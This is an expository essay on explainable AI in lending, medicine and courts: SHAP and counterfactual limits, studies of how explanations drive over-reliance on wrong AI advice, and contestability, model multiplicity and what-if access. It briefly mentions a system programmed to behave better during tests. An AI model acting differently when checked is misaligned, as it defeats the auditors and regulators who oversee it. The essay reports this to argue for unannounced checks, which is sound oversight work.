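A version of SHAP called TreeSHAP calculates exact values for tree models, and the computation grows with the number and size of the trees instead of doubling with every added feature. When Thackshanaramana ran it ten times on the same input, the results were identical. This removes sampling error, but exactness alone does not avoid the limits set by any of the theorems. The informativeness theorem already assumes exact values, so what helps there is a shallow tree. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof does not formally cover trees, because it uses sloping lines and a tree's output moves in steps. But a tree could follow model B's scores in steps, and the exact share assigned to the debt would still be −20.

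A better way to avoid Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is to ask the model directly. The theorem limits what people can infer from attributions, and someone who wants to know whether a change would matter can simply try it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many tries this takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than a rate *L*, and the question is whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. Testing *n* random changes never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

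$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For a change of 5 per cent in one feature, an effect of 1 per cent and *L* = 1, five tries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. For ten features that may have to change together, getting above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 tries. A bank can easily run that many, but Ana can't unless the bank lets her. For linear models, and for extremely small changes to smooth ones, a gradient gives the right answer without repeated tries.

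Fokkema and colleagues' theorem limits explanations that give each person a single direction. A method that lists every direction that would help, such as both a lighter and a darker background, can satisfy a suitable version of smoothness. Ustun and colleagues imagined a refusal letter close to this, listing several changes that would each be sufficient. The conflict also disappears if the approved cases form a convex region, meaning that every mixture of two approved cases is also approved. Each refused person then has exactly one nearest approved case, which shifts smoothly from person to person. Linear models meet this condition, but the photo checker does not, because it accepts very light and very dark backgrounds but not ones in between.

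Reporting the reference, as Sarpong and Commey recommend, would resolve many apparent disagreements, including the one between Ana's two SHAP explanations. All of the theorems would still apply, because models A and B share a reference that everyone knows. To make an explanation informative, the bank would also have to report something about the model, such as the maximum depth of its trees or how far around a counterfactual the decision stays the same.

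Companies can also report uncertainty that comes from model multiplicity. Thackshanaramana proposes a score that averages the rank correlations between several models' explanations of the same decision. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89 per cent of the time. When it was below 0.5, the fifth agreed only 34 per cent of the time. Thackshanaramana proposes sending these low-scoring cases to a person instead of presenting one model's explanation as the reason. The score has no formal guarantees and requires a company to train several models. It also measures only whether the explanations agree, so a method that described all the models wrongly in the same way would score well.

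The rule that the bank refuses everyone without a stable job is a better explanation than any of these numbers. It needs no reference, and it would be informative even if the rest of the model were very complex. For Ana's scorer, an auditor can confirm the rule by reading four rows of the table. With forty features, an auditor could check only a sample of the applicants the rule covers and might miss an exception.

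## Do explanations help the people who read them?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the people who read it, and researchers can find out whether it does only by testing it on people. For example, a loan officer could perfectly understand that a bank refuses everyone without a stable job and still make no better decisions.

Such experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. People understand a model if they can predict its output. They rely on it appropriately if they follow its advice when the advice is right and overrule it when the advice is wrong. They decide better if more of their final decisions are correct. And people like Ana may feel that they were treated more fairly, whether or not the decision about them was right.

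Reliance and accuracy are connected by simple arithmetic. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and the officer follows a share *F* of its right advice and corrects a share *C* of its wrong advice, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,F + (1-a)\,C$$

Suppose the bank's model is right about 80 of every 100 applicants. An officer who follows 90 per cent of the right advice and corrects half of the wrong advice makes 72 + 10 = 82 correct decisions. The bank then adds explanations that the officer finds convincing. The officer now follows 95 per cent of the right advice but corrects only 30 per cent of the wrong advice, which gives 76 + 6 = 82. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the officer accepts 14 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance, and a study that reports only accuracy can miss it.

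### Understanding a model without using it better

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and some people saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose the apartments so that nearly all the predictions were the same in every group. Differences in behaviour therefore came from the presentation.

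People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because its estimates were more accurate than theirs.

One experiment measured the influence of the advice directly. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, *m* the model's prediction and $u_2$ the person's final estimate, the weight of advice is

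$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $800,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight also did not differ meaningfully between the simple, readable model and the complex, opaque one.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median.

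Later work on understanding shows a similar pattern. In a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, described in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned SHAP values into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the bare values 93 per cent of the time, and they tended to understand the model's reasoning much better. But they agreed with the model's decisions about as often as before. In a medical imaging experiment with 118 lay people, counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME and another method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this experiment among the most reliable, but those scores don't measure whether doctors would catch more wrong diagnoses.

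### Do people and models decide better together?

Early studies often reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the model 87 per cent, and people with the model 75 per cent. Anything that leads people to follow such a model more often makes them more accurate, but using the model alone would be more accurate still.

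Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. When people saw the model's answer and its confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, so people and model could make up for some of each other's mistakes. Adding LIME explanations, which highlighted the most influential words, gave 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

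On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages did not show these opposite effects. The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed less with the answers it was unsure about, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

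*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Providing an explanation with the AI's output made no significant difference.

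That last result comes from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that explanations are useless. Some explanations may have helped while others did harm. The experiments all appeared before July 2023 and provide little evidence about explanations that language models write.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Regulators have recommended explanations as a safeguard against faulty medical AI. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They saw predictions from a standard model for some patients, and from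 a model the researchers had made systematically biased for others. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

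With explanations, clinicians regained about 2 of the 11 points they had lost with the biased model, and even this difference could easily be chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see this evidence of bias but did not use it well enough to make up the loss.

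Explanations can add little even when the model is good. The imaging review describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The additional increase with the heat map was not statistically significant.

Some medical studies do report clear benefits, but the results depend on how the studies were designed. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct. In the formula above, *a* is then 1 and accuracy equals *F*, the share of advice that people follow, so an explanation that made clinicians believe all the advice would have produced perfect accuracy.

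### Explanations written by language models

Language models can generate explanations in ordinary sentences, whereas heat maps need interpretation. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Three groups also saw GPT-4o's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

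None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI's predictions more often than people who saw no explanation, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. About 30 per cent of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with 23 per cent of those who read explanations in the two persuasive styles, though that difference could be due to chance.

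Specialists may benefit more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

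Part of this advantage came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning step by step also raised its diagnostic accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent. When Spitzer and colleagues considered only cases where the model was equally accurate in every format, the step-by-step explanations no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

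A third group of radiologists saw five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, each with a short justification. Doctors often work through such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. But when the model's top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists gave it as their own in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. Among radiologists shown a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 25 to 31 per cent.

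*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small benefit from explanations in plain language. The explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, which is a gain of 2 to 4 percentage points in accuracy, without measurably reducing people's ability to overrule wrong advice. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.00 to 1.33, so the true effect could be close to zero.

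Newer models have replaced most of the models used in these experiments. A more accurate model gives wrong advice less often, but a bank still has to know whether its officers will notice when the advice is wrong.

### Why do people follow wrong advice?

One proposed cause is that any explanation persuades, whatever its quality. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high school graduates who knew some science but would struggle to solve the problems used, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, an argument for each answer, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated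 while working on the problem), and a summary of that trace. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

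People who read a one-sided argument or a reasoning trace accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. Acceptance rose more for correct answers, and people who read traces judged as many answers correctly overall as people who read arguments for and against. It therefore seems too strong to call one-sided arguments and traces persuasive but not informative, as Palod and colleagues do. But only the arguments for and against clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points are uncertain.

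In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, neutral explanations increased reliance the most, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect. If explanations do persuade people, they don't seem to do it through rhetoric. People may take the presence of reasons as a sign that someone or something has thought the matter through.

Lack of knowledge is another likely cause. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). They cite an experiment in which people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In an experiment with the same design on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the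 two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

The book review results in Bansal and colleagues' study fit this account: most people could easily see the model's mistakes, and explanations made them more accurate on those cases. The clinicians in the JAMA trial are harder to fit in, since they knew more about lungs than a layperson. But they may not have known how image models go wrong or what a highlighted bone implies about a prediction.

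Too much information can also hide what matters. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people busy with the formula had overlooked the strange apartment with three bathrooms. In their last experiment, they added a note telling some participants that the apartment was unusual, and for those participants the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better when they had priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model. A bank could cheaply copy both measures by having officers record their own view of an application before they see the score and by flagging unusual applicants.

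### Explanations that make checking easier

A reader who doubts a model's answer can either redo the work or trust the model. If the explanation doesn't reduce that work, trusting the model is easier. *To Believe or Not To Believe* offers evidence for this account.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave participants one of three aids for checking AI-generated answers against a document: the full document, passages that a search tool had picked out of it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than people with the full document and did about as well. People with the explanations were also quick, but they trusted the AI too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long.

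Readers given the passages had less to search through but still had to judge for themselves, whereas those given explanations could simply adopt the judgement offered. For Ana's loan officer, the equivalent of a passage would be the payslip or the line in her file from which the software concluded that she had no stable job. The officer could compare it with Ana's application in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why she is a credit risk would take as long to read and give the officer nothing to compare with the application.

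An explanation in words can also work as a check, if the reader can test each step. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran experiments on two kinds of problem. For the first kind, visual puzzles, 27 people tried to find the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone (37.0 per cent correct), again after seeing the AI's answer (49.8 per cent), and again after seeing an explanation (48.8 per cent). Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation had not made them more accurate. A second experiment with 100 people also found no significant benefit from explanations of these puzzles.

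Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
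| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The formula from the loan example reproduces the last figure: 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5. The AI's explanations improved both kinds of reliance, and this was the only group to do better than the AI's own 60 per cent. A likely reason is that everything needed to test an LSAT argument is on the page, so a reader can check each step against the question. A sentence about shapes in a visual puzzle is harder to verify.

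The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, so the better result with ChatGPT-5 suggests that an explanation's content matters as well as the task. But each group had only 20 people, and even the most successful group failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

### Feeling fairly treated by a court

People who receive a decision usually can't overrule it, so researchers tend to measure their trust and perceived fairness. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in two experiments that people consider proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. Giving people a hearing and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret both narrowed the gap.

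Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

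Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 with an explanation of how it reached its recommendation. Explanations seem to have worked mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. This feeling statistically accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanation and trust. The effects are sizeable, but the average participant who got an explanation still leaned towards appealing.

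When the ruling is correct, this effect helps the loser, who is spared a hopeless appeal and may feel better about the court. But the groups differed only in the explanation they read, so the same effect could discourage people who ought to appeal a wrong ruling. One group read only a general description of how the AI worked. That description contained no information about whether the AI got a particular person's facts right, yet it lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself.

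Suppose a court issues 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal, whether or not the ruling was right. If explanations lower that share to 40 per cent in both groups, the court hears 90 fewer groundless appeals, but also 10 fewer from people it has wronged. Useful explanations would reduce appeals against correct rulings and increase appeals against wrong ones.

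Imagining a lost case is also very different from losing one, because a real litigant may have a lawyer, a deadline and a lot of money at stake. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the British justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them. The evaluations it did find relied mostly on operators' reports of how much time they had saved and whether they were satisfied with the systems.

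Researchers could test the more important effect by putting an error in some of the decisions, such as a wrong date or somebody else's debt, and counting how many readers of each explanation find it. Ana might feel respected by a courteous letter about how carefully the bank's software weighs jobs, debts and credit histories. But if the letter left out what the bank had recorded about her job, she could accept the refusal without learning that a clerk had entered it incorrectly.

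## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Suppose Ana does have a stable job, and the bank refused her because a clerk had recorded the opposite. She should have got this loan, so advice on how to get one next time would not correct the error. Offering recourse treats the refusal as correct, whereas contestability means being able to show that it was wrong and have it reversed.

Freiesleben and colleagues think researchers have neglected contestability partly because nobody had defined it precisely enough to study mathematically. They offer definitions and use them to prove that several common kinds of explanation don't give sufficient grounds for reversing a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that disputing a decision changes a person's relationship with the organisation that made it. Someone who wants recourse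 from a bank trusts its advice, while someone who disputes a refusal is looking for a mistake that the bank may prefer to hide.

### Two standards for a correct decision

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it matches the true outcome, meaning that the lender approves people who would repay and rejects those who wouldn't. Because the lender has to rely on predictions, it also chooses a threshold, a probability of repayment that applicants must exceed. A decision is epistemically correct if it matches what the applicant's true features warrant at that threshold.

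Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let *p(x)* be the real probability that someone with features *x* repays. With 1 for approval, 0 for refusal and τ for the threshold, the normatively correct decision $d^*$, the epistemically correct decision $d$ and the bank's actual decision $\hat d$ are

$$d^*=y,\qquad d=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }p(x)>\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \hat d=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

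The bank has only an estimate, $\hat p$, and the features it has recorded, $\tilde x$. Either can be wrong. Even if both are correct, the features may leave out something important.

Suppose the bank requires a probability of repayment above 85 per cent, and 100 applicants have features that give them an 80 per cent chance of repaying. Refusing all of them is epistemically correct. But 80 of them would have repaid, so refusing those 80 is normatively incorrect, though nobody can tell at the time which applicants they are.

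Both standards are the lender's own. An applicant might also object that 85 per cent is too strict, but Freiesleben and colleagues set that kind of dispute aside. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender has more reason to give way when its decision fails its own standards.

They add two weaker levels, at which the error may concern somebody else.

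| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision does not match the true outcome | Important facts that the model left out |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision does not match what the person's features warrant | Corrected data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | The decision about some similar case is wrong | A counterfactual or an anchor, plus a correct intuition |
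| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimated probability for some similar case is wrong | LIME, plus a correct intuition |

### An error somewhere nearby

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas suggested in 2018 that people could find mistakes by comparing explanations with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree they trained on German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. They had allowed the tree to overfit its training data, and it judged about 68 per cent of applicants correctly, whereas approving everybody would have been correct for about 70 per cent.

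If two such similar applications deserve the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the counterfactual explanation doesn't show which. It makes the refusal look absurd, yet the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. This argument is the whole proof of the theorem about counterfactuals.

One of their counterexamples, slightly simplified, shows how an applicant can find a real error in the model and still not be owed a loan. Suppose savings run from 0 to 100 and equal a person's percentage chance of repaying, and the bank wants to approve people above 50. For people below 50, its model doubles the true chance. An applicant with savings of 20 gets an estimate of 40 per cent and is refused. With savings of 26, the estimate would be 52 per cent and the bank would approve the loan. The applicant is right that a difference of 6 shouldn't matter, but the bank should refuse in both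 cases, so correcting the error wouldn't get the applicant a loan.

LIME can also conflict with the intuition that a feature should push the probability in one direction. For the German applicant, LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight, as if borrowing more made repayment more likely. Suppose a larger loan never makes repayment more likely. If the model were exact for everyone nearby, a rising line could not fit its estimates better than a flat one. So if LIME's rising line does fit better, the model's estimate must be wrong for somebody nearby. This conclusion holds when the mean squared error of LIME's line is smaller than the variance of the feature's own contribution, $w_k\pi_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight and $\pi_k$ the sampled value. Even then, the decisions may all be right. A model that estimates a 90 per cent chance of repayment for someone whose true chance is 55 per cent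 is badly wrong, but it is still right to approve them if the threshold is 50 per cent.

An anchor can conflict with the belief that some fact is enough to justify a decision. Suppose large savings are enough for approval, but an anchor shows that the model refuses 95 per cent of nearby applicants who want a long loan. If more than 5 per cent of all nearby applicants have large savings and want a long loan, the model approves too few long-loan applicants to include them all, so it must wrongly refuse some.

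This theorem needs a qualification. If the rule is correct, it is enough to show that refusing an applicant with large savings was wrong, without the anchor. The anchor is weak evidence when the applicant doesn't meet the rule. In practice, few such rules hold without exception, since large debts can outweigh large savings.

Leonelli (2026) makes the stronger claim in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation means challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. That is a fair objection to LIME, but it doesn't apply to a counterfactual, which reports the model's actual output for a second input. The German applicant knew two facts about the model and still could not show which decision was mistaken.

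### When equally good models disagree

To justify a reversal, evidence has to bear on the person's own case. Model multiplicity might qualify, since the bank might have ended up with an equally accurate model that approved Ana. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this problem a "crisis of justifiability", a term it takes from another group.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that the bank draw a random sample of the models that its own selection process could have produced, and count how many approve the person. For a model drawn at random from that process, they prove that

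$$P(\hat d\neq d)\ \ge\ \min\{P(\hat d=1),\,P(\hat d=0)\}$$

Either approval or refusal is the correct decision, and every model that makes the other decision is wrong. The share of wrong models is therefore at least the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse. If 62 of 100 equally good models refuse Ana and 38 approve her, the estimated lower bound is 0.38.

The theorem assumes that the bank has recorded her features correctly and has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. The estimate also tends to be too low when the sample is small. For example, if the possible models split evenly, a random sample of two will agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.5. The average estimate is 0.25, although the true bound is 0.5.

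The 0.38 is a probability over models that the bank might have built. It does not show which side is right about Ana, and it can never exceed 0.5, so multiplicity alone cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. A bound of zero does not prove that a refusal is correct either. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that models can all agree and all be wrong. They suggest combining several models and sending cases with inconsistent predictions to a human expert.

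Serious disagreement between models may be less common than the theory allows. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, trained 78 simple scoring models of similar accuracy on data from RisCanvi, a system Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of people, although they weighted the features very differently. The disputed cases were mostly close to the threshold. Studies of other data, including COMPAS, have often found more disagreement. The Catalan models also had to satisfy extra conditions, such as similar error rates across groups, which may have made them more alike.

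Singh and Castillo would resolve the doubt in the inmate's favour, as criminal courts do for defendants, by using the lowest risk score that any of the models gives. Compared with single models trained on the same data, this policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0 to 27.8 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight, hardly changed, from 70.0 to 70.6 per cent, so the policy mostly shifted the burden of errors from inmates to the public.

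That may be the right choice when the alternative is keeping someone in prison. It is harder to defend for loans, because an applicant who can't repay also suffers from a mistaken approval. Ana's 38 approvals are a good reason for a person to review her case, but they could justify a reversal only if the bank also had a principle for who should bear the risk of a mistake.

### Correcting the record

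An explanation makes a stronger case that a decision was wrong when it shows that the decision depended on incorrect data. If Ana's job had been recorded correctly, she would have scored 60 and the bank would have approved her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a model is epistemically correct and a person shows that their true features would have produced a different decision, then the original decision was epistemically wrong.

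The assumption is strong, because no real model is epistemically correct about everyone. But if the bank rejects it in Ana's case, the bank questions the model it relied on to refuse her. Ana can put the bank in this awkward position without knowing how the model works.

Correcting some errors would not help her. If the clerk had instead recorded a low debt as a high one, the refusal would stand even after the correction. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend what-if access, which lets people submit a limited number of altered inputs they choose and see what the model would have done.

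Applicants also have to find out what the lender recorded. They usually know only what they entered themselves, and the lender may have added a duplicate entry in a credit history or a court record that belongs to someone with the same name.

### Facts the model left out

A decision can be wrong about a person even when the recorded facts are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student whom a professor accuses of cheating. The student produces earlier drafts, handwritten notes and a version history showing that the text grew gradually. The accusation may have been reasonable given the text alone, but it no longer is given this additional evidence, which they call overruling evidence. If the bank's record on Ana had been accurate, a signed contract for a permanent job starting next month could have been overruling evidence in her case.

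They argue that such evidence should be considered because ideal predictions based on more facts do not lead to more wrong decisions on average. However, their proof counts all wrong decisions equally, so it holds only if the threshold is 50 per cent. Suppose the bank requires a chance of repayment above 85 per cent, and 100 applicants each have a 90 per cent chance. It approves them all, and 10 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have an 80 per cent chance. The bank now refuses the second 50, of whom 40 would have repaid, so its wrong decisions rise from 10 to 40.

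The bank may still be better off, because a threshold of 85 per cent implies that a default costs it much more than a missed customer. Extra evidence reduces the expected cost of mistakes, weighted as the threshold implies. This gives the lender a good reason to look at Ana's contract, but it doesn't guarantee fewer wrong refusals.

The bank also has no model that includes the contract, so Ana would have to explain why the contract makes her more likely to repay, and she and the bank would have to negotiate. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should be most willing to listen when their model is inaccurate or very uncertain about the person. Sometimes no such evidence exists, as with an applicant who would repay only because of a future lottery win.

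### Which mistakes do counterfactuals miss?

Huang and Grote ask whether an explanation shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, which is a lower standard than showing that the decision should be reversed. By that standard, counterfactuals are sometimes useful, especially for challenging discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that the model would have selected an otherwise identical white applicant for an interview, that alone may be grounds for a complaint.

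This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern whether a model has misjudged someone's features. Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside as an ethical ground for contesting decisions. In a discrimination complaint, the applicant objects to the model's use of race and doesn't have to prove that the prediction was inaccurate.

Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a black woman who would have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man. Checking every combination of ten such either-or features would take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 counterfactuals. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to send can leave out the embarrassing ones.

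Counterfactuals are worse at revealing mistakes when a generally reliable pattern does not fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with that condition tend to have too much iron. The explanation "if you were not vegan, the model would not have rated you high-risk" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him.

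Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find wrong data. Aisha, another invented applicant, is refused a mortgage because the bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake if it happened to mention a ratio that she already met, but not if it mentioned only her savings. It would be simpler to show Aisha her record and ask whether it is right.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own counterfactual questions to the model, with help from case workers who know the law, the statistics and earlier disputes. This is close to what-if access, except that the case workers also help people decide what to ask. Without that help, Yaojun might not think to ask about iron, even with unlimited queries.

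### Would access to evidence help people win?

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. In the resolved cases, people who had at least some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without any succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation made little difference. In four cases people had a detailed explanation but no such evidence, and all four failed.

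Stewart does not claim that access caused the successes. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is a sign of a strong case. The figures fit the argument that explanations are not enough, but they don't measure how much Ana's chances would improve if she could query the model.

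Stewart proposes a form of what-if access that would allow 50 queries on the model version that made the decision. In one invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant named Maria scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. Changing only her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse the decision.

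### What could a lender answer?

A lender could object that what-if access would reveal its model. A limit of 50 queries, which Stewart thinks prevents this, would not protect a simple scorer. If forty yes-or-no features each add a fixed number of points, an applicant who knows her own score can work out all the points with forty queries by changing one feature at a time. Ana's scorer would take only seven queries, one for each of the other kinds of applicant. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" instead of a score would reveal less. A dishonest company might also program its system to behave better during tests, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

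Training many models costs money too, and each would have to meet the same standards of accuracy and fairness as the one in use. The lender could add that multiplicity affects approvals as well as refusals. If 38 of 100 models would have refused an applicant whom the lender approved, the bound for that approval is also 0.38, yet nobody proposes withdrawing the loan. The lender would be right that disagreement among models doesn't by itself favour the applicant.

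In response to complaints about cost and secrecy, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a right to contest decisions is meaningless without the evidence to use it. They question whether a lender that can't support such challenges should automate the decision at all. Their argument is most convincing when the decision relied on wrong data. Showing Ana her record and rerunning the model with the correct job would cost the bank almost nothing and reveal very little about its model.

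### What the law lets people see

European law gives people the clearest access to this kind of evidence, which is the easiest to obtain, through their right to see their personal data. Ana can also submit facts that the model left out, using her GDPR right to give her point of view. For loans, the new Consumer Credit Directive, as reproduced by Lawplayer, goes further by letting consumers request a review of both the automated assessment and the decision.

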